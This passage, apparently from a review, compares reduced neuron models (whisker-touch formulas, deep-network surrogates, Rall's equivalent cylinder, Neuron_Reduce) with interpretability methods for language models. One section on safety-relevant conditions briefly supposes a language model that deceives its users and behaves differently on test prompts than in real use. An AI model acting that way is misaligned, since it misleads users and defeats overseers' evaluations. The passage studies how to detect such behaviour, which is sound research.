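Both processes were common in the simulations. Calcium spikes occurred in 18 per cent of 1,000 simulated touches to one neuron model. The formula correctly predicted whether the cell fired in 86 per cent of the trials with a calcium spike and 90 per cent of those without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It was about equally accurate whether the NMDA currents in the far dendrites were weak or strong. For this stimulus, then, a modeller can predict firing without representing either process separately.

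The NMDA receptors still matter. When Bast and colleagues halved or removed the NMDA conductance in a detailed model, the cell responded less to every whisker. They then fitted new formulas to the altered cell and found that the filters had changed. They concluded that NMDA receptors lengthen the time over which the cell adds up its inputs and give distant synapses more influence. The formula fitted to the cell without NMDA conductance was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.99999.

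Because they refitted the formula, this experiment shows what NMDA receptors contribute to the filters but does not test the original formula. The original would have failed such a test because it depends only on the timing, distance and type of active synapses and on past spikes. Given the same synaptic input, it would have predicted the same response as before, but the detailed model's response fell.

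The formula did better when the input changed and the cell stayed the same. Cells at the border of layers 5 and 6 supply much of the drive after a touch, especially a touch to a neighbouring whisker. Bast and colleagues removed these cells' touch-evoked activity from the reduced models' input without refitting the models. Responses became weaker and limited to fewer whiskers, as they had when the group silenced the same cells in the detailed simulation and in living rats. The pattern of the effect matched, but they did not report how closely its size did.

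Bast and colleagues say that the formula covers only one condition. It cannot predict bursts (several spikes in quick succession), which are more common when an awake rat's whisker is touched. Another condition would need its own detailed simulation and perhaps further terms in the formula.

*Modelling structure-function relationships from neurons to networks in the cerebral cortex* (Fruengel, 2025) reports later simulations in which touch-evoked bursts depended on exactly where inputs from the thalamus contact the cell. The bursts also needed excitation from within the cortex and sometimes the right activity before the touch. Fruengel suggests that such bursts may help start conscious perception. If so, the stimulus that made the simple formula possible also left out a response that is very important to the animal.

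### Covering a wide range of inputs

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained the seven-layer network that Cao and Yamins use as an example of good prediction without a physical mapping. They spread excitatory and inhibitory synapses evenly over the whole dendritic tree of a detailed model and activated them at random, without trying to imitate any particular stimulus. The activation rates kept changing, at speeds that differed between simulations. The cell could receive from 0 to 800 excitatory spikes over 100 milliseconds.

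On new inputs of this kind the network reached an AUROC of 0.991 and explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the soma's voltage. It also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model.

The AUROC looks nearly the same as the one for Bast and colleagues' best-known case, but the two figures come from different inputs and do not show that the models are equally good. A high AUROC can also coexist with many false alarms when spikes are rare. The cell fired about once a second, so only about 1 in 1,000 of the one-millisecond steps contained a spike. Beniaguev and colleagues set the threshold so that the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the remaining steps:

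$$999\times 0.002\approx 2\ \text{false alarms per second}$$

Some of these may have been real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, so they also compared the timing of the two spike trains.

When the cell's synapses had no NMDA component, a much smaller network was enough, with one layer of 128 hidden units between input and output. A network with a single hidden unit, which can do little more than add up weighted inputs, still could not match the cell. Bast and colleagues' formula also adds up weighted inputs, but it was almost perfect for whisker touches without NMDA.

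The two groups used different neuron models and synapses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the complexity of a neuron's input-output behaviour depends on the inputs as well as the neuron. As Beniaguev and colleagues point out, the size of a trained network is only an upper limit on that complexity, because training may have missed a smaller network that works just as well.

Training on varied inputs helped the networks predict responses to inputs unlike those they were trained on. In one test, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on random activity at nine synapses on a single dendritic branch. They then activated the synapses one after another at 5-millisecond intervals, in many orders. Such regular sequences would almost never occur in the random training data. The network's predictions of peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the detailed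 model's values, compared with 0.86 for an index that other researchers had designed for this kind of sequence. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network for the whole cell also generalised well to inputs far outside its training range.

That is a strong reason to prefer the deep network for simulating a large network of cells under many conditions. The deep network is less useful for understanding why a cell fired. A person can see from Bast and colleagues' filters that distant synapses have little effect, but the seven-layer network is harder to interpret because it mixes 128 channels at every layer.

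### Studying a language model one condition at a time

One proposal for interpretability is to apply Bast and colleagues' approach to language models. Researchers would pick a condition that matters for safety and search for the few input features that predict the output in that condition, without trying to explain everything else the network does. Someone worried about deception, for instance, would study situations in which deception would be useful to the model. The reasoning is that a reduced model can have at most two of accuracy, simplicity and generality, and that people who need to understand a dangerous behaviour can most easily give up generality.

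The neuron work supports the idea that a model can be both simple and accurate if it only has to cover a narrow range of inputs. Language models are easier to study in one respect, because interpretability researchers can run them on any text and record every activation. Bast and colleagues had to estimate the synaptic input from anatomy and recordings, and they would need a new detailed simulation for each new condition.

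But the approach only works if researchers can sample the condition they care about. Bast and colleagues had recordings of how the different types of input cell respond to a whisker touch. Nobody has a comparable sample of the situations in which a language model would deceive its users. Researchers can write prompts that seem likely to produce deception, but the model may process these differently from the inputs it receives in use. A reduced model fitted to the prompts would then describe how the network behaves in tests but might not describe how it behaves in use, and checking its accuracy on more test prompts would not reveal the problem.

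A narrow reduced model may also produce normal-looking output for inputs outside its range. If the net input in Bast and colleagues' formula is higher than any in the training simulations, the formula returns its highest recorded spike probability. Given input from an awake rat, it would still produce plausible spikes, but no bursts. A simple rule for a language model could fail in the same way, by predicting ordinary behaviour when the network does something else. Anyone relying on several narrow models therefore needs a reliable way to tell which condition applies.

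Under the proposal, researchers would also prefer describing the computation to describing the parts that carry it out. A description of the computation can become wrong when the parts change, as the whisker formula would without NMDA receptors. Researchers would therefore have to test the description again after any further training.

Studying one condition at a time is therefore a good way to get a model that people can understand, but it gives little assurance about safety unless researchers can both sample the dangerous condition and recognise it when it occurs.

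### Whether circuits hold on other prompts

Circuit researchers usually study one condition at a time, because they look for a circuit using a set of prompts built to represent a task. They then tend to call the result the circuit for that task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether such circuits still work when the task stays the same but the prompts change.

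They used four tasks and three language models. In one task, entity binding, the prompt says which object is in which box and the network has to name the object in a given box. The others were choosing the right name in a sentence about giving, adding two numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. For each task they wrote variants that differed in grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit on 600 prompts of each variant, keeping the top 5 per cent of the network's connections, and tested it on 200 prompts of another variant. If $f(C_i,D_j)$ is the circuit faithfulness score on variant $j$ of the circuit found on variant $i$, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

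$$f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

They counted a failure only when the loss was larger than the variation expected from sampling different prompts. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of variants.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
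| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. However, 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a network uses different mechanisms for the same task. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other's mechanism and more. The results are therefore strong evidence that circuits work only on a limited range of inputs, but weaker evidence that networks solve these tasks in entirely separate ways.

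Other changes to the prompts make little difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for the circuits that five language models of different sizes use to copy a sequence, and varied only how common the words in the prompts were in the training data. The 75 circuits contained different connections for rare and common words, but they worked well on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of circuit performance.

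This result is more credible because, in a control experiment, the same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used separate components for two rules. The tests could still have missed differences of up to about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy in the copying task.

The two studies are compatible because replacing a common word with a rare one doesn't change the prompt's structure, while asking about the eighth object instead of the first changes the position from which the network must retrieve the answer. Rai and colleagues found that transfer in entity binding got steadily worse as the positions moved further apart.

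Comparing the connections in two circuits is a poor substitute for testing each circuit on the other's prompts. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the typical overlap (where 1 means identical circuits) was almost the same for pairs that transferred in one direction (0.55) as for pairs that transferred in both (0.54). In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, even repeated searches with equally common words produced different sets of connections.

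The test must also be strict. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hide differences in what the chosen connections can do.

Circuits also transfer unevenly in tasks closer to ordinary reading. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) looked for circuits that handle the relations between statements, such as cause or contrast. Circuits found with one annotated collection of texts generally worked well on other collections, including some based on different theories of what makes a text coherent. But on the hardest collection, they reached only 50 per cent faithfulness with 100 connections.

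### Mixed prompts and rare conditions

A researcher might try to avoid these failures by searching for a circuit on a wider mixture of prompts, but this can mislead, because one circuit can score well on two tasks even when the circuit found for each task does badly on the other. Rai and colleagues found this with addition and entity binding. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, as good as or better than the separate circuits on their own tasks.

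That circuit was mostly a combination of the two others. Of its connections, 28 per cent occurred in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit. It could be good enough for reproducing the network's answers, but it would be wrong to present it as the mechanism behind both tasks, and the mistake could not be detected from the high scores.

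Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer. They then group prompts with similar patterns and find a separate circuit for each group. The circuits worked to different degrees on different groups of prompts. Grouping prompts this way seems better than dividing them by hand, since people may draw distinctions that make no difference to the network. The groups are treated as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by how well circuits transfer between groups.

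Sorting cannot reveal a mechanism that none of the collected prompts activates. Even when a rare condition is in the data, an average can hide it. Suppose 99 per cent of prompts ask about the first object, where the circuit scores 0.93, and 1 per cent ask about the eighth, where it scores 0.27. If the network itself performs equally well on both, the overall score is

$$0.99\times0.93+0.01\times0.27\approx0.92$$

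The circuit looks almost as good as before, although it is nearly useless for the rare questions. Anyone making a safety claim should therefore report the score for each group of prompts, especially the worst one, because the rare group may be the reason for studying the network.

Researchers may be able to detect some of these failures while a network is in use. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) measures how far the circuit that language models use for arithmetic in digits is also active when the problem is in words. Models that did not engage the circuit almost always failed to transfer their ability to the new format, and models could fail even when they did engage it. The measure can be used on individual problems without knowing the correct answers, and it predicted success at least as well as probes trained on thousands of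 examples.

A similar measurement could warn people that a circuit-based explanation doesn't cover a particular input. It would be less informative about harmful behaviour than about arithmetic. When a model stops using its arithmetic circuit, it usually gets the sum wrong, which is easy to notice. But it might stop using the circuit researchers have studied and still do something harmful competently, using other parts of the network.

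## Reducing a neuron model by preserving its electrical responses at the soma

Bast and colleagues fitted their whisker formula to simulated trials, so they could vouch for it only on similar inputs. A modeller can sometimes avoid this limit by deriving the reduced model from the detailed model's equations. If the derivation is correct, the two models agree on every input that meets its assumptions, including inputs nobody has simulated. The modeller then has to find out how far a real neuron departs from those assumptions.

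### Rall's equivalent cylinder

The best-known derivation of this kind is by Wilfrid Rall. In the 1950s, many physiologists believed that synapses far out on the dendrites had almost no effect on a cell's output. Rall set out to calculate that effect and found that some branching dendritic trees have exactly the same influence on the soma as a single unbranched cylinder.

The derivation treats the dendrites as passive, meaning that their membrane has a constant leak and no voltage-controlled channels. Two formulas describe a passive cylinder of diameter $d$:

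$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{d\,R_m}{4R_a}},\qquad G_\infty=\frac{\pi d^{3/2}}{2\sqrt{R_mR_a}}$$

$R_m$ is the resistance of a unit area of membrane, and $R_a$ is the resistivity of the fluid inside the cell. The length constant $\lambda$ is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37 per cent of its starting value in a very long cylinder. A dendrite's electrotonic length is its physical length divided by $\lambda$. $G_\infty$ is the conductance for current entering one end of a very long cylinder.

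Suppose a parent branch splits into two daughters. If the daughters' values of $G_\infty$ add up to the parent's, current flows past the branch point as though the parent had simply continued. Since $R_m$ and $R_a$ are the same throughout, this requires

$$d_{\text{parent}}^{3/2}=d_1^{3/2}+d_2^{3/2}$$

This is the 3/2 power rule. Two equal daughters obey it if each has about 63 per cent of the parent's diameter.

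*Equivalent Cylinders* (Ermentrout, 1998) gives two further conditions. The daughter branches must have the same electrotonic length, and their tips must all end the same way, usually sealed so that no current escapes. Ermentrout's example is a small tree in which three branches 1 micrometre thick join to form one 2.08 micrometres thick. This branch and another of the same thickness then join a trunk 3.3 micrometres thick. The paths to the tips differ by 2 per cent in electrotonic length, which Ermentrout accepts as close enough. The whole tree becomes one cylinder, 3.3 micrometres thick and about a tenth of a length constant long.

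### What the cylinder preserves

A synapse usually sits on one branch, but the cylinder has no branches. Rall and John Rinzel explained why this makes no difference at the soma in a 1973 paper, reprinted in Rall (1995), *The Theoretical Foundation of Dendritic Function*. A current $I$ entering one of two identical sister branches is equivalent to $I/2$ entering each sister, plus another $I/2$ entering the first and $I/2$ leaving the second. The added and withdrawn currents cancel at the branch point, so only the equal currents affect the trunk and soma, and the cylinder reproduces their effect exactly.

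The cancelling currents do affect the voltage in the branches, raising it in the branch that receives the input and lowering it in the sister branch by the same amount. The cylinder's voltage is the average of the two, so it is too low for the branch that receives the input and too high for its sister.

People have nevertheless used the cylinder to draw conclusions about the branches. In a commentary on the 1973 paper in Rall's book, Charles Wilson describes a common argument that if the dendrites are electrotonically short, a signal must reach the soma almost intact. This is true of a cylinder but not of a branching tree, where thin branches have a high input resistance and a signal loses most of its voltage on the way from them to thicker ones. From a far tip to the soma, a steady voltage typically falls about tenfold and a brief one a hundredfold or more.

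Real dendrites also violate Rall's conditions. They rarely satisfy the 3/2 power rule, according to *Optimal Current Transfer in Dendrites*. Pyramidal cells have a long apical dendrite and several short basal ones, so the tips lie at very different electrotonic distances from the soma. Modellers can still apply Rall's rule to collapse such a tree into a cable of varying thickness, but the result is only approximate.

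### How Neuron_Reduce builds its cylinders

Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, found a way to use cylinders without requiring the tree to obey Rall's rule. Their program, Neuron_Reduce, replaces each stem dendrite (a dendrite leaving the soma, with all its branches) by the one cylinder that matches it on two electrical measurements. It works as follows:

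1. The program removes all voltage-controlled channels and keeps the leak, which makes the cell passive.
2. It detaches each stem dendrite from the soma and calculates the input resistance at the cut end, $R_{00}$.
3. It finds the place in that dendrite with the lowest transfer resistance to the cut end. This value, $R_{0L}$, belongs to the tip that is electrically farthest from the soma.
4. It calculates the length and diameter of a sealed cylinder that has the same $R_{00}$, $R_{0L}$, $R_m$ and $R_a$, and the same membrane capacitance per unit area.
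5. It puts the synapses and the voltage-controlled channels back, each at the point on the cylinder that has the same transfer resistance to the soma as its original position.
6. It divides the cylinder into compartments, usually a tenth of a length constant long, and merges synapses in the same compartment if they have the same time course and reversal potential (the voltage at which their current stops). Every incoming spike keeps its own arrival time.

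The fourth step has a unique answer. For a steady current injected at electrotonic distance $X$ along a sealed cylinder of electrotonic length $L$, the transfer resistance to the soma end is

$$R_{0X}=R_\infty\,\frac{\cosh(L-X)}{\sinh L},\qquad R_\infty=\frac{2\sqrt{R_mR_a}}{\pi d^{3/2}}$$

At the soma end, where $X=0$, this gives $R_{00}=R_\infty\coth L$. Dividing the value at the tip by the value at the soma end removes the diameter:

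$$\frac{R_{0L}}{R_{00}}=\frac{1}{\cosh L}$$

The two measured resistances therefore determine $L$, and $R_{00}$ then determines the diameter. Since the transfer resistance falls steadily along the cylinder, each value between $R_{00}$ and $R_{0L}$ occurs at exactly one point, which determines where each synapse is placed.

For example, a stem dendrite might have an input resistance of 200 megaohms and a lowest transfer resistance of 100 megaohms, so $\cosh L=2$ and $L=1.317$. If $R_m$ is 15,000 ohm cm² and $R_a$ is 150 ohm cm, the diameter is about 3.1 micrometres and the length constant is about 883 micrometres, so the cylinder is about 1,160 micrometres long. The reduction places a synapse with a transfer resistance of 150 megaohms where $\cosh(L-X)=1.5$. This is at $X=0.355$, or about 313 micrometres from the soma, regardless of the synapse's distance from the soma in the original tree.

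### What the derivation guarantees

The program matches the input resistance as well as the transfer resistance because the dendrite has to go back on the soma. Once it does, some of the current flows into the soma and the other dendrites. If these have a combined conductance $G$, the transfer resistance from site $j$ becomes

$$R'_{0j}=\frac{R_{0j}}{1+G\,R_{00}}$$

If the rest of the cell in the example has a resistance of 50 megaohms, the synapse's transfer resistance drops from 150 to 30 megaohms in both the detailed and reduced models, because they have the same $R_{0j}$, $R_{00}$ and $G$. A steady current of 0.05 nanoamperes at the synapse then raises the soma's voltage by 1.5 millivolts in both. In a passive cell the responses to several currents add up, so the guarantee covers any combination of steady currents at any number of places. It also covers the voltage at a dendritic site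 when current is injected at the soma, because swapping the injection and recording sites doesn't change the response.

Synaptic currents are brief, however. For these, matching the steady response preserves the area under the soma's voltage curve:

$$\int \Delta V_{\text{soma}}\,dt = R'_{0j}\int I_j\,dt$$

A pulse that delivers 0.1 picocoulombs through the example synapse produces a voltage response with an area of 3 millivolt-milliseconds in both models, but one model's response could have a higher peak and end sooner. The formulas also work for a current that oscillates at any chosen frequency, and the cylinder then matches the size of the response at that frequency. Amsalem and colleagues tried a range of frequencies and found that zero, the steady case, gave the best results in simulations with active channels, so they chose what to preserve partly by testing. For an apical site they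 examined, the reduced model's response to currents oscillating at about 10 to 100 cycles per second was somewhat too large.

Removing the channels can also make the passive cell in the derivation quite unlike the resting cell. Makarov and colleagues measured the soma's input resistance in the same layer 5 pyramidal cell model that Amsalem and colleagues used. Blocking the HCN channels, which open when the voltage falls, raised it from 40 to 74 megaohms. Neuron_Reduce puts the channels back afterwards, but no theorem guarantees that the two models will then still agree, so the evidence for the complete model has to come from tests.

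### Tests with active channels

The layer 5 model has eight basal dendrites and one apical dendrite, and Neuron_Reduce cut it from 642 compartments to 50. Amsalem and colleagues put 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory synapses on the dendrites and activated them at random for 50 simulated seconds. The detailed model fired 11.8 times a second, and the reduced model fired 11.3 times a second.

Two models can fire at the same rate but at different times, so the group also measured spike synchronization, which is roughly the share of spikes that occur at nearly the same time in both models. It was 0.8, so about a fifth of the spikes had no match in the other model, even though the rates differed by only 4 per cent. The table gives this score for other inputs and cells.

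| Cell | Input | Spike synchronization |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 pyramidal | Random | 0.8 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal | Rising and falling rhythmically | 0.75 to 1 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal, from a simulated cortical circuit | Replayed from that circuit | 0.71 |
| Layer 6 tufted pyramidal | Random | 0.74 |
| Layer 2/3 large basket | Random | 0.85 |
| Layer 4 double bouquet | Random | 0.91 |
| Eight cortical cell types, 11 models of each | Random | Averages from 0.43 to 0.86 |

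The last row is the most useful for someone planning to reduce a new cell. Amsalem and colleagues describe the results as highly faithful for 13 assorted models, including a human pyramidal cell and a Golgi cell from the mouse cerebellum. But in the larger sample, the average score for at least one cell type was only 0.43. The score also rose with the cell's firing rate. A modeller can't assume that a good result for one cell type will hold for another, even though the derivation is the same.

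The reduced layer 5 model did better than two alternatives. One was the cable of varying thickness based on Rall's rule. The other put every synapse on the soma and scaled down its conductance to allow for the voltage lost along the dendrite. Since this second alternative used the same cylinders as Neuron_Reduce, its worse performance suggests that keeping the synapses on the dendrites helped.

With 10,000 synapses, the detailed model took 2,906 seconds of computing time to simulate 50 seconds of activity, and the reduced model took 68.7 seconds, making it about 42 times faster. Using fewer compartments or merging the synapses helped only a little alone, but doing both helped a great deal. The speed-up reached 250-fold with very large numbers of synapses, partly because above about 75,000 synapses the detailed model no longer fits in the processor's fast memory and slows down disproportionately.

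### Calcium spikes and the order of inputs

Two further tests examined what the dendrites do. In the first, Amsalem and colleagues injected a brief current at the soma of the layer 5 model, which produced one spike. When they added a current at a calcium-rich region of the apical dendrite, the dendrite produced a long calcium spike, which triggered two more spikes at the soma. The reduced model also produced a calcium spike and a burst in response to the two currents, but it was somewhat too excitable. The spikes in its burst came closer together, and sometimes there was an extra one.

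In the second test, they placed 12 synapses 25 micrometres apart along a basal dendrite and activated them one after another. Rall had predicted that activating them from the tip towards the soma would produce a larger and later response at the soma than the reverse order. Neuron_Reduce mapped the 12 synapses to five places on the cylinder, and the reduced model still showed this difference.

The group also activated the synapses in many shuffled orders. The reduced model's peak voltages were too high by an average of 1.71 millivolts with AMPA receptors alone (fast excitatory channels that the local voltage does not control) and 4.80 millivolts with NMDA receptors added. Subtracting each model's response to the soma-to-tip order reduced the average differences to 0.11 and 0.35 millivolts.

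That is good evidence that the reduced model can tell the sequences apart. But the subtraction removes a constant error that would matter in a real cell. A soma typically needs to rise by 10 to 20 millivolts to reach its spike threshold, so an error of 4.80 millivolts is about a quarter to a half of that rise. The reduced model could rank every sequence correctly and still fire in response to sequences that don't make the detailed model fire.

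### Why local events go wrong

Most of the known failures occur because Neuron_Reduce preserves the transfer resistance from each site to the soma but lowers the input resistance at the site itself. Suppose the synapse in the earlier example was on a thin branch with a local input resistance of 510 megaohms. At the synapse's new position, with the rest of the cell attached, the formula for a sealed cylinder gives only about 70 megaohms. A steady current of 0.05 nanoamperes would then raise the local voltage by about 25 millivolts in the detailed model and 3.5 millivolts in the reduced one, although the voltage at the soma would rise by 1.5 millivolts in both.

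If the input were really a fixed current, this would matter only to someone recording from the dendrite. But a synapse opens a conductance $g$, and its current shrinks as the local voltage approaches the reversal potential. If that potential is $E$ millivolts above rest and the site's input resistance is $R'_{jj}$, the steady response at the soma is

$$\Delta V_{\text{soma}}=\frac{R'_{0j}\,g\,E}{1+g\,R'_{jj}}$$

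With a conductance of 1 nanosiemens and $E=70$, the voltage at the soma rises by about 1.4 millivolts in the detailed model and 2.0 millivolts in the reduced one. The reduced model can therefore produce the wrong response at the soma even when the dendrite has no voltage-controlled channels, and the error is in the same direction as those in the sequence test.

NMDA receptors can push the error the other way, because a local voltage that is too low can leave them partly shut. Spike synchronization was high at all firing rates with AMPA receptors alone, but with NMDA receptors it was poor at low rates and improved markedly only above about 7 spikes a second. This is a serious limitation because many cortical cells fire more slowly than that, including the one that Beniaguev and colleagues simulated.

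Merging branches causes a related problem. Amsalem and colleagues compared the voltages in dendritic branches that Neuron_Reduce maps to the same compartment, and found that they could differ greatly. The compartment's voltage was close to their average, much as in Rall's pair of sister branches. Averaging does little harm when the branches behave alike, but it removes a sodium spike confined to one small branch. Amsalem and colleagues recommend simulating the full tree when such events matter.

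The merging also means that the reduced model must respond identically to some inputs that the detailed model responds to differently. For example, ten synapses could be spread across ten apical branches, and another ten could be close together on one apical branch, all with the same transfer resistance to the soma. Neuron_Reduce moves both groups to the same point on the cylinder, so the reduced model must respond to both in the same way. But packing synapses together can determine whether a cell fires, as it did in Makarov and colleagues' simulations.

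Amsalem and colleagues reply that neurons in a large circuit probably receive fairly random input, and that the reduced models capture most of the voltage statistics for such input. The strength of this defence depends on the circuit. In Fruengel's simulations of whisker touch, bursts depended on exactly where thalamic inputs contacted the cell. A modeller who assumes random placement therefore needs anatomical evidence for it, or at least a test with clustered synapses.

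### Preserving more than one response per synapse

Other derivations preserve more. *Model reduction of strong-weak neurons* (Du, Sorensen and Cox, 2014) starts with a detailed model of the locust neuron that detects approaching objects, a rake-shaped caricature with 879 compartments. Twenty tines receive the input and pass it along a bar to a handle, which produces the spikes. Voltages in the tines and the bar stay close to rest, so linear equations describe them well. Du and colleagues replaced those equations with a much smaller set that matches the first three moments of the response where the bar meets the handle. The first moment is the steady response, which Neuron_Reduce also matches, and the later ones carry information about timing.

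The handle is too nonlinear for this treatment. Du and colleagues instead simulated spikes in it and kept the three voltage patterns that accounted for most of the activity, so only part of their reduction is a derivation. The final model had 8 compartments and ran 20 times faster. Like the detailed model, it spiked when all the tines received current together and stayed silent when the same amount of current arrived at scattered times and places. Timing errors in the spiking region were under 0.1 milliseconds. The speed-up is smaller than Neuron_Reduce's, and the timing was measured in one stylised cell whose dendrites hardly respond actively.

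It is also possible to keep the local input resistance. Wybo (2026), in *The Neural Analysis Toolkit Unifies Semi-Analytical Techniques*, describes a method that starts from a table of resistances between chosen sites. The diagonal holds each site's input resistance, and the other entries are the transfer resistances. Inverting the table gives the conductances of a compartmental model that has all of these resistances. In the running example, the soma has an input resistance of 40 megaohms once everything is attached, so for the soma and the thin branch

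$$\begin{pmatrix}40&30\\30&510\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\text{M}\Omega^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}26.2&-1.5\\-1.5&2.1\end{pmatrix}\text{nS}$$

The resulting two-compartment model has a coupling conductance of 1.5 nanosiemens. Its steady responses are correct at both sites, which no placement on the cylinder could achieve. But the modeller has to decide in advance which sites matter, and the match again holds only near the state in which they calculated the resistances. Wybo, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses*, extend the idea to active dendrites with a least-squares fit.

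### Choosing how much of the tree to reduce

DendroTweaks, the toolbox by Makarov and colleagues, uses Neuron_Reduce's equations, but the user can select any stretch of dendrite and replace only that stretch and the branches beyond it with a cylinder. The resulting models range from the full tree to a soma with a few unbranched dendrites.

The derivation supports this well. At least for steady currents, a passive subtree affects the rest of the cell only through its input resistance at the point where it attaches, and the cylinder that replaces it has the same input resistance. The branches the user keeps therefore retain their steady passive responses, including their local input resistances. Someone interested in the tips of the apical dendrite could keep those and collapse the basal dendrites, where local errors would matter less.

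Makarov and colleagues reduced the layer 5 model both partly and fully, then injected 0.5 nanoamperes at the soma. The partly reduced model, which kept some of the apical branches, came closer to the original number of spikes than the fully reduced one. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one current in one cell. Injecting current at the soma also does little to test whether separate branches still process their inputs separately, which is the main reason for keeping them.

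Two features of DendroTweaks weaken the guarantee. The first is how it sets channel densities. It gives each reduced compartment the average channel density of the original pieces that map to it, then fits a smooth or step-like curve to these averages so that the model is easy to export. If one of two merged branches has a dense patch of calcium channels and the other has none, the cylinder that replaces them gets a patch of intermediate density, which may be too low to start a calcium spike. The three versions of the layer 5 cell differed in their number of calcium-rich patches.

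Second, DendroTweaks leaves out the step that moves each synapse to its matching point. Users place synapses on the reduced tree themselves, which is convenient for building new models, but a given synapse then keeps the same steady effect on the soma only if the user places it by transfer resistance. Makarov and colleagues also warn that moving inputs from separate branches onto one cylinder can create new clusters.

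Users can check the reduced cell by running the same measurements on it and the original. These include input resistance, the loss of voltage along a dendrite, firing rate at different currents, and how far a dendrite's response to many synapses departs from a simple sum. Makarov and colleagues concede that even partial reduction alters how a cell combines its inputs. They suggest using this by reducing the tree to several levels and seeing which computations disappear. If collapsing a group of branches leaves a response unchanged, the separate branches were probably not needed for it.

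### Derived guarantees for neural networks

Something close to Rall's result exists for artificial networks without nonlinear functions. If each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, two layers collapse exactly into one:

$$W_2(W_1x)=(W_2W_1)x$$

The single layer gives the right output for every input, but the intermediate values are lost, as they are with the cylinder. In real networks, the nonlinear functions between layers break this equality. Du and colleagues dealt with nonlinearity in the tines by staying close to the cell's resting state. A language model has no resting state to return to between inputs, so a linear approximation made for one prompt may be useless for the next.

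Interpretability researchers have therefore looked for other kinds of guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that most methods for finding circuits are heuristic or approximate, and that small changes to the input can make a circuit unfaithful. It uses techniques from neural network verification, which prove statements about a network's behaviour over a continuous region of inputs instead of testing examples from it, to find circuits with guarantees that hold throughout the region.

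A verified circuit's guarantee is stronger than Neuron_Reduce's in one way, because the proof covers the network with its nonlinear functions in place, whereas Rall's mathematics applies only to a cell without its active channels. It is weaker in another way, because cable theory covers steady currents of any size at any point on the dendrites, while the circuit's guarantee holds only for the region of inputs someone chose. Such regions are easy to define for images, where every pixel can change by a small amount, but harder to define for text, because one word cannot be changed gradually into another. A proof about small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt would not cover a reworded question.

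*Certified Circuits* (2026) proves that a circuit will stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. The method repeatedly deletes random parts of the data, searches for the circuit again, and leaves a component undecided when the results do not clearly agree. The resulting circuits were smaller than uncertified ones and worked better on unfamiliar data. This helps with the instability that makes many published circuits hard to trust. But the proof does not compare the circuit with the network, so a consistently biased search could produce a certified circuit that is wrong about how the network works.

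## Mapping a neural network onto a simpler causal model

A causal model, unlike a circuit, needs a mapping from its variables to the network's activations. The theory of causal abstraction provides an exact test of whether a causal model and its mapping are faithful to the network. But the result depends heavily on the mapping, and a flexible enough mapping can make almost any network appear to carry out almost any algorithm.

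### Causal models and the consistency condition

A structural causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that calculates its value from the values of others. To run the model, one sets the inputs and applies the rules in order until every variable has a value. Neural networks and short algorithms both fit this description. So does a compartmental neuron model, if the voltage in each compartment at each moment counts as a separate variable.

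An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Variables that depend on the altered one may then change, but the variables it used to depend on stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues compare two causal models with a condition that can be written as

$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(D_i)\bigr)=\text{Run}\bigl(R_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

$D$ is the detailed model, $R$ is the reduced model, and $D_i$ is $D$ with the intervention $i$ applied. "Run" gives the values of all a model's variables after it has run. The function $\tau$ translates a state of $D$ into a state of $R$, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on $D$ into the matching intervention on $R$.

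On the left, one intervenes on the detailed model, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first, then applies it to the reduced model and runs that. Both procedures must give the same state for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so behavioural equivalence is a special case of this condition.

Causal abstraction usually also requires the mapping to give each variable of the reduced model its own cluster of variables in the detailed model. A function computes the reduced variable's value from the values in its cluster. The clusters can't overlap, and any variables outside them are the parts the reduced model omits. A reduced model that satisfies the condition under such a mapping is called a constructive abstraction of the detailed model.

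Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The causal model has one intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. They set the network's weights by hand and gave it 24 intermediate neurons. The mapping assigns four neurons to each variable and leaves out the other 16.

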